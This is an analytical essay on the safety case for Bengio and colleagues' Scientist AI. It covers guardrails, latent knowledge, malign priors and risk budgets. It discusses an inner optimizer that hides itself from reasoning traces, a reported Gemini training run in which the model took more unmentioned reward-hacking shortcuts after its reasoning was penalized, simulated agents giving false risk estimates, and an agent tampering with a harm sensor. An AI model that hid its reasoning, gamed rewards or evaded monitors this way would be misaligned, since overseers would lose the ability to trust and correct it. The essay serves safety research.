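*S* measures how rare each harmful pattern of errors is, and *N* is the number of such patterns. *K*₀ allows for random networks being more dangerous than random points on the sphere, and *K* allows for accidental correlations during training. Bengio and colleagues expect *K* to grow with the number of harmful errors that must coincide, not with the total number of questions, which is astronomically larger.

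In the example, *S* is about 20 if a dangerous Predictor needs 2% of its error to fall on the harm questions, and about 206 if it needs 5%. Suppose there is a single pattern, *K*₀ is zero, and *K* is 100, the number of harm questions. The limit is then about 10⁻⁴⁶ with the 5% requirement, but it is far above 1 with the 2% requirement and so rules out nothing. The result may therefore not be reassuring even if *K* grows as slowly as Bengio and colleagues expect.

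A real network's errors are also unlikely to spread evenly over a sphere. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result could fail if the errors that matter for harm lie in "flat" directions, where large changes in the network barely affect the loss. Giving harm questions more weight in training should make those errors increase the loss more, provided the training questions resemble the real ones.

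The argument about rarity also depends on where training starts. *R*_shell describes networks with random weights, which have no reason to contain an organized plan. The same argument doesn't apply to the near-term proposal to fine-tune a frontier model, because such a model may already contain many of the skills and habits that a dangerous Predictor needs.

### Safety in the limit

Readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small can fall back on a simpler result. As training continues, the Predictor *Q*ₜ is supposed to approach the posterior, so the system's behaviour should approach that of a Guardrail that uses the posterior itself. If that ideal system is safe, the real one becomes safe in the limit:

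lim *a*(*Q*ₜ) = *a*(*P*ₙ) ≤ *A*_safe.

This result requires the Predictor to converge, but it does not depend on how common dangerous Predictors are. It gives no guarantee at any particular point before convergence, so it is of little use to a developer who has to decide whether a network is ready after a certain amount of training.

The Predictor could also converge on most questions but not on the ones that matter most. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after finite training it may still be overconfident on rare questions. A system that answers ten million questions a day with an error rate of one in a million makes ten errors a day. Accidental errors would probably do no coordinated harm, but an inner optimizer could err only on the few questions where errors would help it.

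The other assumption, that the ideal system is safe, needs separate support because the Guardrail checks answers one at a time. Suppose α is 0.05 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues recognize this gap and suggest a total risk budget for the whole deployment, which the system could divide among its answers.

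### A test that could refute the claim

Nobody can yet calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad directly, so Bengio and colleagues propose looking for evidence against the claims about them. Researchers would create many randomly initialized and many trained Predictors, sort them into bands by loss, and search for dangerous ones, particularly in the bands where training tends to finish. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, since the search might have missed them.

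In a related test concerning *C*_bad, researchers could check whether the features that influence training, such as gradients and curvature, predict which Predictors within a band are dangerous, as judged by some measurable proxy. If these features predict danger well, that would suggest that training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident.

Both tests face practical problems. A random network almost never has a low loss, so ordinary sampling would find few or no examples in the low-loss bands, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. Researchers could instead examine trained Predictors and measure the fraction that are dangerous. If they trained 3,000 and correctly found all of them safe, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000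 is dangerous. But training 3,000 large models would be very expensive, and that limit would still be about 1,000 times higher than one in a million. Researchers would also have to recognize a dangerous Predictor, which is difficult if it behaves well during tests.

### Knowledge that the Predictor does not report

Researchers could recognize a dangerous Predictor more easily if they could find out what it has learned. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things its developers don't know. Paul Christiano and two co-authors set it out in 2021. The problem is difficult because developers can reward only answers they can judge. A system that reports what people would believe gets the same reward as one that reports the truth, until their answers differ in a case that people can't check.

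Suppose the Predictor's network has inferred from scattered clues that the laboratory testing the new alloy invented its results. This fact may influence the Predictor's forecasts about railings even if its answer to "did the laboratory invent its results?" doesn't reflect it. The Predictor would still count as honest if that answer matched the posterior.

In the 2025 talk, Bengio offers a partial solution. The system treats a probability close to 1 as "true", one close to 0 as "false" and anything else as "unknown". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's worst possible error is to answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. People could then trust its confident answers, though an "unknown" would not show that it had learned nothing. This would suit a Guardrail, which can block any action that the Predictor is not sure is safe.

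Future harm is usually uncertain, so it doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Bengio proposes asking about its probability instead. "The posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false once the prior and data are fixed, even if nobody knows whether the harm will occur. The Predictor can answer "unknown" if it lacks the computing power to decide.

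This asymmetry between confident and unsure answers would be useful, but it holds only in the limit. In a real network, an inner optimizer could give a confident but false answer, so the solution cannot replace the argument that such optimizers are unlikely. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio mentions uncertainty about how the Predictor will interpret statements. He suggests comparing its use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

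### Reading the Explainer's traces

The Explainer is another partial solution to the problem of latent knowledge, because people can read its statements as a trace of how the system reached an answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the Predictor can express its latent knowledge in words, an explanation that involves a hidden agent should appear in some of the traces. They also rely on the training penalty for inconsistent probabilities to discourage explanations that don't support their conclusions.

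Suppose the Guardrail has to judge a request for instructions on handling a dangerous chemical. The trace gives a 95% probability that the person works in a licensed laboratory, a 0.1% chance of harm if so and a 10% chance if not. The combined risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.006.

If the Predictor reported a risk of 0.01% instead, that figure would conflict with the other probabilities in the trace, and training could penalize the error. But the Predictor could also lower the reported risk to about 0.1% by raising the first probability to 99.9%, and the trace would contain no contradiction. Detecting this would require other evidence about the person, or related questions on which the Predictor gave incompatible answers. The trace makes a false assumption easier to find, but people could still miss it.

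Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem is partly unsolved. A network may contain beliefs it cannot express as statements, and an inner optimizer could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They again rely on the theorem here, because such an optimizer would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue is rare. The traces are therefore an additional check, and the argument against a well-hidden optimizer still depends on *C*_bad.

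### When models stop mentioning shortcuts

A recent incident at Google shows how training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage.

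During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

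Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused it to stop in the earlier run. Google treats the incident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other kinds of penalty may have a similar effect. In the open-source reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour made its written reasoning unfaithful, according to *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only*.

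The case applies only partly to Scientist AI. Google's model was trained by reinforcement learning, so it was rewarded for shortcuts that worked, whereas the Predictor would not be rewarded for bringing about an outcome. The Predictor's explanations would also directly affect its answers through the probabilities of the statements, while a language model can write one line of reasoning and act on another. And Scientist AI's objective is supposed to penalize explanations for being inaccurate or inconsistent, not for revealing something unwelcome. If the best explanation for some records is that a person was scheming, the Predictor should not be penalized for giving that explanation a high probability.

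The lesson applies more directly to what developers do with the traces. Suppose they train 1,000 Predictors, of which ten contain an inner optimizer, and nine of the ten reveal it in their traces. Discarding those nine reduces the dangerous share from 1% to about 0.1%, though the traces don't reveal the one that remains. If the developers instead adjusted the nine until their traces looked harmless, they might remove some of the optimizers and train others to leave no sign in the traces, and they couldn't tell which had happened by reading the traces.

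Penalizing suspicious traces would also violate the requirement that the posterior be the only Predictor with a perfect score, because a correct explanation might look suspicious. The full design therefore rules out such a penalty in principle. The near-term version is at greater risk because the frontier model that developers fine-tune may already have learned to omit things from its written reasoning.

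## Agents among the hypotheses of a Bayesian reasoner

An inner optimizer would make the Predictor's answers differ from the Bayesian posterior, but even answers that matched the posterior exactly could be dangerous. The posterior is a weighted average of many theories, some of which may contain agents who predict the data well because they want to influence whoever uses the predictions.

Paul Christiano made this argument in 2016 about the universal (or Solomonoff) prior, an idealized prior that covers every computer program. A program *n* bits long has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability of a sequence of data is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, the reasoner compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. If these were 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, it would assign a probability of 8/9 to the next digit being 0. A program's running time does not affect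 its weight.

### Programs that contain whole universes

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement of Christiano's argument, considers several programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the entire universe from the beginning and then finds the person in it. The second program may be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than any room on Earth is in. A third program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe has simpler laws, this program may be the shortest of the three.

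The post compares this to a made-up programming language in which people must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to use one command that runs ordinary Python and write the rest in Python. The program then loses any security features the made-up language had.

The universal prior is dangerous in this way if all of the following are true:

- Some very short programs produce universes in which agents with goals evolve.
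- Some of these agents work out that people elsewhere use such a prior to make important decisions, and want to influence them.
- The agents can control the part of their universe that the program prints.
- They predict our data well enough for their program to compete with honest theories.

The post uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, to estimate how short such a program might be. It suggests that 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method of reading out one cell, and it treats 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, the observations that people feed into the prior before an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. These figures are guesses, and nobody has found a 16-byte program that produces intelligent life.

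The agents can also choose which predictions to attempt. They gain nothing by predicting events in a lifeless universe, so they can concentrate on the users they might influence. The post suggests that this narrows their task to between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and to perhaps one decision in a thousand. Concentrating this way would multiply their weight in those cases by 10⁹ to 10¹², the same gain as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

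### One wrong answer

Suppose a reasoner has a million past records and only two theories. One describes the world correctly, and the other predicts whatever some agents decide to output. Each record has the same probability under both theories, so the data never change their relative weights, which depend only on how long each theory is.

Somebody then asks whether running a new computer program would cause a disaster. The honest theory gives a risk of 60%. The agents want people to run the program because it would serve their goals, so their theory gives a risk of 0.01%.

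| Length of the agents' theory | Weight of the agents' theory | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the honest theory | 0.1% | 59.9% |
| The same | 50% | 30.0% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 20 bits shorter | 99.9999% | 0.01% |

If people run the program and it causes the disaster, the new record favours the honest theory by 0.60/0.0001, or 6,000 to 1, which is about 12.6 bits. That is more than enough to overcome a 10-bit lead, but a theory with a 20-bit lead would still outweigh the honest one by 175 to 1. Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, so even strong enough evidence would not correct it until a later training run, unless somebody mentioned the disaster in the context of a question.

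Some predictions can't be checked before they are used. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use the universal prior to predict the output of somebody who thinks in a sealed room for a year. The real output isn't available until the year is over, so anyone who acts on the prediction sooner can't check it first.

### Whether the agents could succeed

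The most doubtful premise is that the agents could control the output. Agents inside a program can't observe what it prints. They might guess that the output depends on some simple feature of their universe, but they would not know whether that feature produces a 1 or a 0. They would also have a reason not to interfere, since their theory could lose its weight if they guessed wrong.

Christiano replies that honest theories have a similar problem, because a program that simulates our universe also has to specify one keyboard or camera at one time, which is complicated. The agents' program only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. The agents could also try to control many possible outputs at once.

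Learning when to lie would require the agents to simulate other universes, and they might prefer to use the computing power for something else. Different groups of agents might also want different things, so their influence could cancel out. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could dominate. Even 100 equally influential groups could share the opportunities if each acted with a probability of 1%. These replies keep the argument plausible, but its conclusion depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

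A reviewer of the post argued that the problem extends beyond the universal prior. In the reviewer's account, a reasoner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of universe contain simulators, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain why it sees the world from one particular point. A theory without simulators needs many extra bits to specify that point, and the hypothesis that somebody is simulating exactly that point of view may need fewer. A commenter suggested that an AI could hold back whenever its motives conflicted, as they might if it suspected a simulation. The reviewer answered that an AI that paused at every small conflict would always be paused, while one that tolerated some conflict would still follow the malign hypotheses because it would find them astronomically more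 likely. The commenter conceded that these were good points but could not imagine being more than 95% confident in an argument of this sort.

### Longer theories and costly theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds to Christiano by name. It argues that a theory needs extra bits to describe an agent's hidden goals, probably many more than 10 if the goals are elaborate, and that each extra bit lowers the theory's prior.

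This is a good reply to a theory that takes an honest account of the world and adds an agent to it. "The ordinary laws of physics hold until somebody asks about this program" has to be longer than the ordinary laws alone. But in Christiano's argument, the agents evolve in a universe with short laws and work out for themselves that they should predict well now and lie later, so the program doesn't have to specify that strategy. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this point against the general claim that a malign predictor must be more complex than an honest one. The honest theory and the agents' theory describe different universes, and either could be shorter.

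The 2025 paper's other reply is that a theory will tend to lose weight if it takes too much computation to evaluate. Scientist AI may have to use its own inference machine to estimate how well a theory explains the data, and the estimate for such a theory will tend to be too low. To get any prediction from the agents' theory, the machine would have to compute a universe up to the point where a civilization evolves, which would take an extreme amount of computation. If the machine underestimated the probability of each record by 1%, the agents' theory would lose about 145 bits over 10,000 records, far more than its 20-bit lead in the table.

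However, that protection comes from the approximation. The exact posterior gives a theory full credit for its predictions no matter how long they take to compute. More computing power could therefore restore weight to the agents' theory, even though it is supposed to make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the exact posterior. A capable reasoner might not need to run the simulation if it could work out roughly what such agents would want.

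Designers could choose a prior that penalizes computation. The speed prior reduces a program's weight according to the logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps would lose about 100 bits. Evan Hubinger has argued that even fast programs might be malign. A program may save time by searching quickly for a predictor and accepting one that is slower than necessary, and that predictor could use the extra running time to pursue other aims.

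### What averaging adds

Scientist AI averages the predictions of many theories, so an honest theory can still trigger the Guardrail when it has little weight. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.01% if nobody runs the program, and the Guardrail blocks anything that raises the log-odds of disaster by 0.05 or more (about a 5% rise in the odds). If the agents' theory is 10 bits shorter, the honest theory has only about a thousandth of the total weight. Its prediction still makes the estimated risk nearly seven times as high as it would be without the program, so the Guardrail blocks the program.

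The agents' theory would have to be about 17 bits shorter to get past the Guardrail. That is a real obstacle, but agents might gain 30 to 40 bits by choosing their targets. The Guardrail's sensitivity also makes false alarms easy to cause. A theory with a weight of one in 100,000 that predicted certain disaster would raise the odds by about 10%, enough to block a harmless program.

Contextualization may also help. The simulation hypothesis has an advantage because it explains a reasoner's point of view, but Scientist AI's records are statements about the world, with sources and dates. Bengio and colleagues also treat the choice of which statements to record as separate from the causal models. A theory should therefore gain little by explaining why the dataset contains these particular records. It would still gain weight by being short and by making the records probable, so contextualization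 might reduce the agents' advantage without removing it.

### Neutrality of the prior

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put more emphasis on a neutral prior. They want the prior to be broad, and they want neither the choice of prior nor the updating to depend on the effects of using the resulting Predictor. They also expect mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful plan to occupy a small part of the space of models, since most mechanisms lack the coordination such a plan needs.

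Neutrality in this sense is a property of the procedure. Bayes' rule does not distinguish a theory that predicts well because it is true from one that predicts well because agents inside it are trying to predict well. The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant does not rule out the second kind, since it applies whatever theories the posterior contains.

Although harmful mechanisms are rare, they could still dominate the prior if the theories containing them are short, because the prior gives shorter theories more weight. One 20-bit theory has as much weight as about a million 40-bit theories. In the 2025 talk, Bengio assumed "a fairly uninformed flat prior", but a prior over infinitely many theories cannot be completely flat, because equal probabilities could not add up to 1.

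The designers must also choose a language for writing theories, and a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests making this choice depend on very precise historical data, so that agents in other universes would find it hard to predict which version of the prior people will use. The remedy would fail if those agents could simulate the history in enough detail, or if agents in many universes could coordinate.

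Designers can't simply exclude the agents' theories, because the prior has to give every causal model some probability. Bengio and colleagues want the class of models to be broad enough to include a correct one. A language that can express every known scientific theory can also describe a simple universe with agents in it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but argue that this would not make the posterior itself malicious, because it has no objective for its own outputs. If such a model became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They add that such a model would make the system more cautious, since a posterior that correctly models a malicious agent assigns a high probability to the harm that agent would do.

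The point about caution is convincing for agents in the world that the Predictor describes. If the records suggest that a supplier is faking safety tests, the posterior should assign a higher probability to accidents, and the Guardrail should withhold more answers. But the agents in Christiano's argument choose the predictions. Their theory gives the disaster a probability of 0.01% because they picked that number, and the theory includes no warning about the agents.

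Asking for explanations would work if the Explainer put the theory into words, for example as "somebody is simulating these records". But the prior also covers theories written in computer code. A 16-byte program that produces a universe would contain no description of its inhabitants. People would have to run the program or analyse it very well to discover them.

### Judging the posterior by its own probabilities

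The safety theorem of 2026 does not settle this case, because it uses the posterior, *P*ₙ, to decide which Predictors are dangerous. Suppose the designers allow the log-odds of harm to rise by at most 1, and the agents' theory has a 20-bit lead. Under *P*ₙ, the risk of disaster is about 0.01% whether or not people run the program. The rise is therefore close to zero, and a Predictor that recommends the program counts as safe, even though the log-odds would rise by 9.6 under the honest theory.

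The theorem does cover a similar failure in training. If *P*ₙ assigns the agents' theory a weight of 0.1% and the trained Predictor assigns it 99.9%, the Predictor is wrong. Bengio and colleagues count this among the coordinated errors that they argue are rare. But if *P*ₙ also assigns the theory 99.9%, the Predictor has made no error.

Bengio and colleagues' simpler result about safety in the limit has the same gap. It assumes that a system using *P*ₙ behind the Guardrail stays within the designers' limit, which they say people must check or assume for each kind of harm. That condition is also about *P*ₙ's own probabilities, so a posterior dominated by the agents' theory could satisfy it. Testing the system on questions with known answers would not reveal the problem, because the agents would answer those correctly.

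Bengio and colleagues exclude cases where somebody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on such tampering, because a prior chosen in good faith could still give weight to the agents.

A counterfactual oracle would be just as vulnerable if it learned about the world with a similar prior. Its reward encourages it to report its best estimate, but the agents would have chosen that estimate. With an erasure rate of 1%, people would have a 99% chance of reading the false answer before it was scored. A low-bandwidth oracle would limit how much the agents could convey, but they would need only one bit to say that an unsafe program is safe.

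### Models of people that might have experiences

Accurate models of people could lead to what Bostrom calls "mind crime", harm to simulated minds, even if every answer were true. If a system predicted a patient's reaction to a painful treatment by simulating the patient in enough detail, the simulation might feel pain too. The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists prizes for readers' comments, including $20 for one by cousin_it on "simulating suffering agents". Wei Dai won $120 for a comment about the short description length of simulated aliens who predict accurately.

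The worry assumes that the right kind of computation is enough to produce experiences, and that accurate prediction sometimes requires computation of that kind. Predicting how many patients will complete a treatment probably takes only statistics, but predicting word for word what somebody will write after a year in a sealed room may require much of the same thinking the person would do. If a system did simulate people in such detail, a question about 1,000 patients, averaged over 100 possible explanations, could involve 100,000 simulated patients.

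The main safeguards of the three designs control the system's outputs or goals, so they do little about the experiences of any minds simulated inside it. Boxing confines a simulated mind along with the system, and a reset for the next question could make that mind relive the same events. Erasing a counterfactual oracle's answer doesn't undo the computation that produced it, and rewarding accuracy may encourage more detailed simulations.

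Scientist AI's lack of goals has no bearing on whether its models of people feel anything. It favors compact theories and uses a neural network instead of full simulations, which makes detailed simulated minds less likely. But these features are meant to improve efficiency and accuracy, and they don't limit how detailed a model of a person can become.

The Guardrail would not prevent such suffering even if designers listed it as a harm. It compares the effects of releasing an answer with the effects of withholding it, and by then the Predictor has already done the computation. The Scaffold would have to reject questions that could cause such suffering before the Predictor began computing an answer, so its designers would need to know which kinds of computation produce experiences.

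## Using an honest oracle to restrain or to drive an agent

The Guardrail checks Scientist AI's own answers, but the same method could check actions proposed by other AI systems. The older designs did not focus on this use. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, treats the oracle itself as the source of danger. Bengio's group accepts that people may build powerful agents despite the risks, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists guarding them among the three main uses of Scientist AI. An agent would submit each action before taking it, the Predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and ordinary code would block the action if the estimate was too high.

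### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is right. A majority vote could overrule the member with the right theory, but deferring to whoever predicts the highest risk ensures that the estimate is not too low. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also has to account for each theory's posterior probability.

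Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water supply and proposes to raise the pressure in an old main.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a burst | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Its joints are worn | 8% | 5% | 0.0040 |
| It is cracked | 2% | 60% | 0.0120 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 1.7%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this one if it used the average. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product, the cracked main, and uses that theory's full risk of 60%, so it blocks the action.

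Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that this rule eventually works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the theories are all different and can be numbered in a list, and that the true one has a prior above zero. As data accumulate, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 and at some point overtakes every other theory's. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must predict a higher risk, so the rule never underestimates the true risk. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, and the rule can fail before then. If the main is cracked but that theory's posterior is still only 0.1%, its product is 0.0006. The rule then picks the worn-joints theory and reports a risk of 5%.

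An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The paper's second theorem covers this case by limiting how far the true theory's posterior is likely to fall. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the cracked main theory is true and had a prior of 10%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.5%. The paper compares the inverse of the posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, buying it and selling at that price would be profitable on average.

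The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each one that has at least a fraction *k* of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If *k* is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action,

true risk of harm ≤ the highest risk under any theory that the guardrail keeps.

For the water main, δ = 5% and a prior of 10% require *k* to be below 0.5%. With *k* = 0.4%, the guardrail keeps all three theories and again uses 60%.

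This rule would also help against the agents in Christiano's argument, who predict the data well in order to mislead people later. When their theory was 20 bits shorter than the honest one, the honest theory had about a millionth of the weight, so its warning barely affected the average. A guardrail with *k* below one in a million would keep the honest theory and count its warning in full. But it would have to do the same for every other theory with at least that much weight, including any that predicted disaster for no good reason.

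### Ten actions that can explode

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated "bandit", a problem in which an agent chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. In each of 10,000 episodes, the agent had ten actions to choose from and up to 25 turns. Ten yes-or-no features described each action, and a hidden list determined which features earned a reward. All 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start, and the agent updated its probabilities after each noisy reward.

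If a reward exceeded a fixed threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at the average reward they expected from the best action in a typical episode. An action with exactly that average would cause an explosion half the time, and one with an average one point lower would cause one about 16% of the time. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety, as the pursuit of profit sometimes does.

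For comparison, the researchers also tested a guardrail that used the average risk and a "cheating" one that used the true risk. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, since taking a 10% risk on all 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion. With stricter limits, it allowed almost none. The averaging guardrail also prevented deaths under strict limits, but the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating one, and deaths were frequent under looser limits.

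The second theorem's guardrail behaved very differently depending on *k*. With *k* close to 1, it kept few theories, rarely rejected an action and allowed frequent deaths. With *k* close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The first theorem's guardrail was about as cautious as the second's with a low *k*, even though the observations were not independent.

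The prior explains much of this. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95% confidence needs *k* to be below about 1/20,000. The theorem guarantees nothing when *k* is above 1/1,024, as it is in all the intermediate settings. The guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true chance of exploding was 50%, it usually underestimated the risk when *k* was large.

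### Whether the guarantee assumes what it should prove

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 draft post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, criticizes the assumption that the true theory is among those considered. The post argues that to check this assumption, people would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate in every respect that matters for harm, which is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The post adds that if the assumption fails, the theorem has no approximate version to fall back on.

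The last point is too strong, because the 2024 paper describes a fallback for independent data. The posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, judged by how well they predict the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm. If no theory allows for subsidence under the water main, the closest one may predict every pressure reading correctly but put the chance of a burst at 0.1% when it is really 30%. The posterior may also keep shifting between theories. If a coin is fair and the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, each theory will at times look almost certain.

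The charge of circularity is weaker, because designers can include the true theory without knowing which one it is by considering a very broad range of theories. But this makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, so that its prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For 99% confidence, *k* must then be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Some theory with that much weight will predict disaster from almost any action, so the guardrail will block nearly everything, as it did in the experiment with a low *k*. The guarantee can therefore be useless in practice even if the assumption is reasonable.

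Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. Another open problem is finding the cautious theory quickly enough, since the agent has to wait during the search. They also want to work with partial theories, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, because a complete theory of the world is too large to use.

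An agent may also tamper with the records from which a guardrail learns about harm. The theories "a burst has happened" and "the sensor has recorded a burst" predict the same data while the sensor works. If the agent disables the sensor and a burst goes unrecorded, the data will start to favour the second theory, and the guardrail may learn to protect the sensor's readings instead of the town. If *k* is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the sensor first fails, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the first theory counts tampering as a harm.

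### The Guardrail's rule and the sum of small risks

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule, which limits how much an answer adds to the risk. For a harmful event *H* and a context *c*, they define the increase from releasing the answer *q* as

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(release *q*)) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(release nothing)).

A negative result counts as zero, and the Guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α. Suppose α is 0.1 and the risk is 0.1% if the system releases nothing. The Guardrail would release an answer that raises the risk to 0.105%, since Δ is about 0.05, but withhold one that raises it to 0.12%, since Δ is then about 0.18.

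*Q* is a single averaged probability, so this rule resembles the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment more than the cautious ones. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting α low enough to allow for errors in the estimate. But α limits the relative increase in risk, so the absolute increase it permits depends on the initial risk. With α = 0.1, an answer may raise a risk of one in a million by up to about one in ten million, or a risk of 50% by up to about 2.5 percentage points.

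Small increases can also compound, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. With α = 0.1, a hundred answers that each stay just below the limit could multiply the odds of harm by almost 22,000.

| Risk if the system releases nothing | After one answer | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 99.6% |

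The Guardrail does not detect risk that accumulates over many answers, because it compares giving each answer only with withholding it. By the hundredth question, the risk from the first 99 is already part of the baseline.

A risk budget would limit the total increase. If the designers set it at 1, the odds of harm can grow by a factor of at most 2.7, and each of 100 answers can have a limit of 0.01. A service that gives ten million answers would need a limit of one ten-millionth per answer, far below the precision of any realistic risk estimate. The system could instead deduct each answer's estimated increase from the budget, so harmless answers would not reduce it. Once the budget ran out, the system would have to withhold every answer with any estimated risk, and a hostile user could use up the budget on purpose. Resetting the budget after each conversation makes sense only for harms that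 stay within one conversation. Bengio and colleagues mention several such schemes but leave most of the details to future work.

Adding the increases also assumes that the answers act separately. Suppose two halves of a recipe for a poison are each harmless alone. If the same person asks for both, a Guardrail that has the first half in its context can predict that the second will complete the recipe. It needs a shared history to detect this when two people ask from separate accounts. The 2026 paper makes the history of past queries an optional part of the context.

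### When doing nothing is dangerous

The rule uses withholding as its baseline, so withholding has to be safe. Withholding an answer is often safe, because people can wait or ask someone else. But an agent may have no safe way to withhold action. If the agent that runs the water supply refuses to raise the pressure during a large fire, the hydrants may run dry.

Suppose *H* is a death in the town, with a probability of 10% if the agent does nothing. A proposal that lowers this to 9.9% has a Δ of zero and passes, even if another proposal would lower it to 2%. The Guardrail can only reject proposals, so it will not search for the better one. The result is worse if *H* covers only burst pipes, because the Guardrail may block the extra pressure without taking the fire into account.

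Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where withholding an action is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. A driverless car on a motorway cannot just stop choosing, so its default might be to slow down and pull over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests handing control to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds. The Guardrail's rule depends on having a safe default of one kind or the other, but somebody still has to design it for each use and show that it is safe.

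### Who decides what counts as harm

The designers choose *H* and can describe it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues treat this choice as a moral decision that people should make, and do not try to settle it. The Predictor can consider several meanings of a vague description and give each a probability. The 2025 plan is stricter, since its guardrail estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible reading of the safety rule. If one plausible reading of "do not harm residents" forbids cutting off their water for an afternoon, that guardrail could reject a routine repair.

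Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand "optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. This is a fair reply for a Predictor that has no goals and so never searches for gaps in the definition, but it is not quite complete, because their training objective must also give enough weight to questions about *H*. If designers think of a new harm after training, the Predictor may have had less training on questions relevant to that harm.

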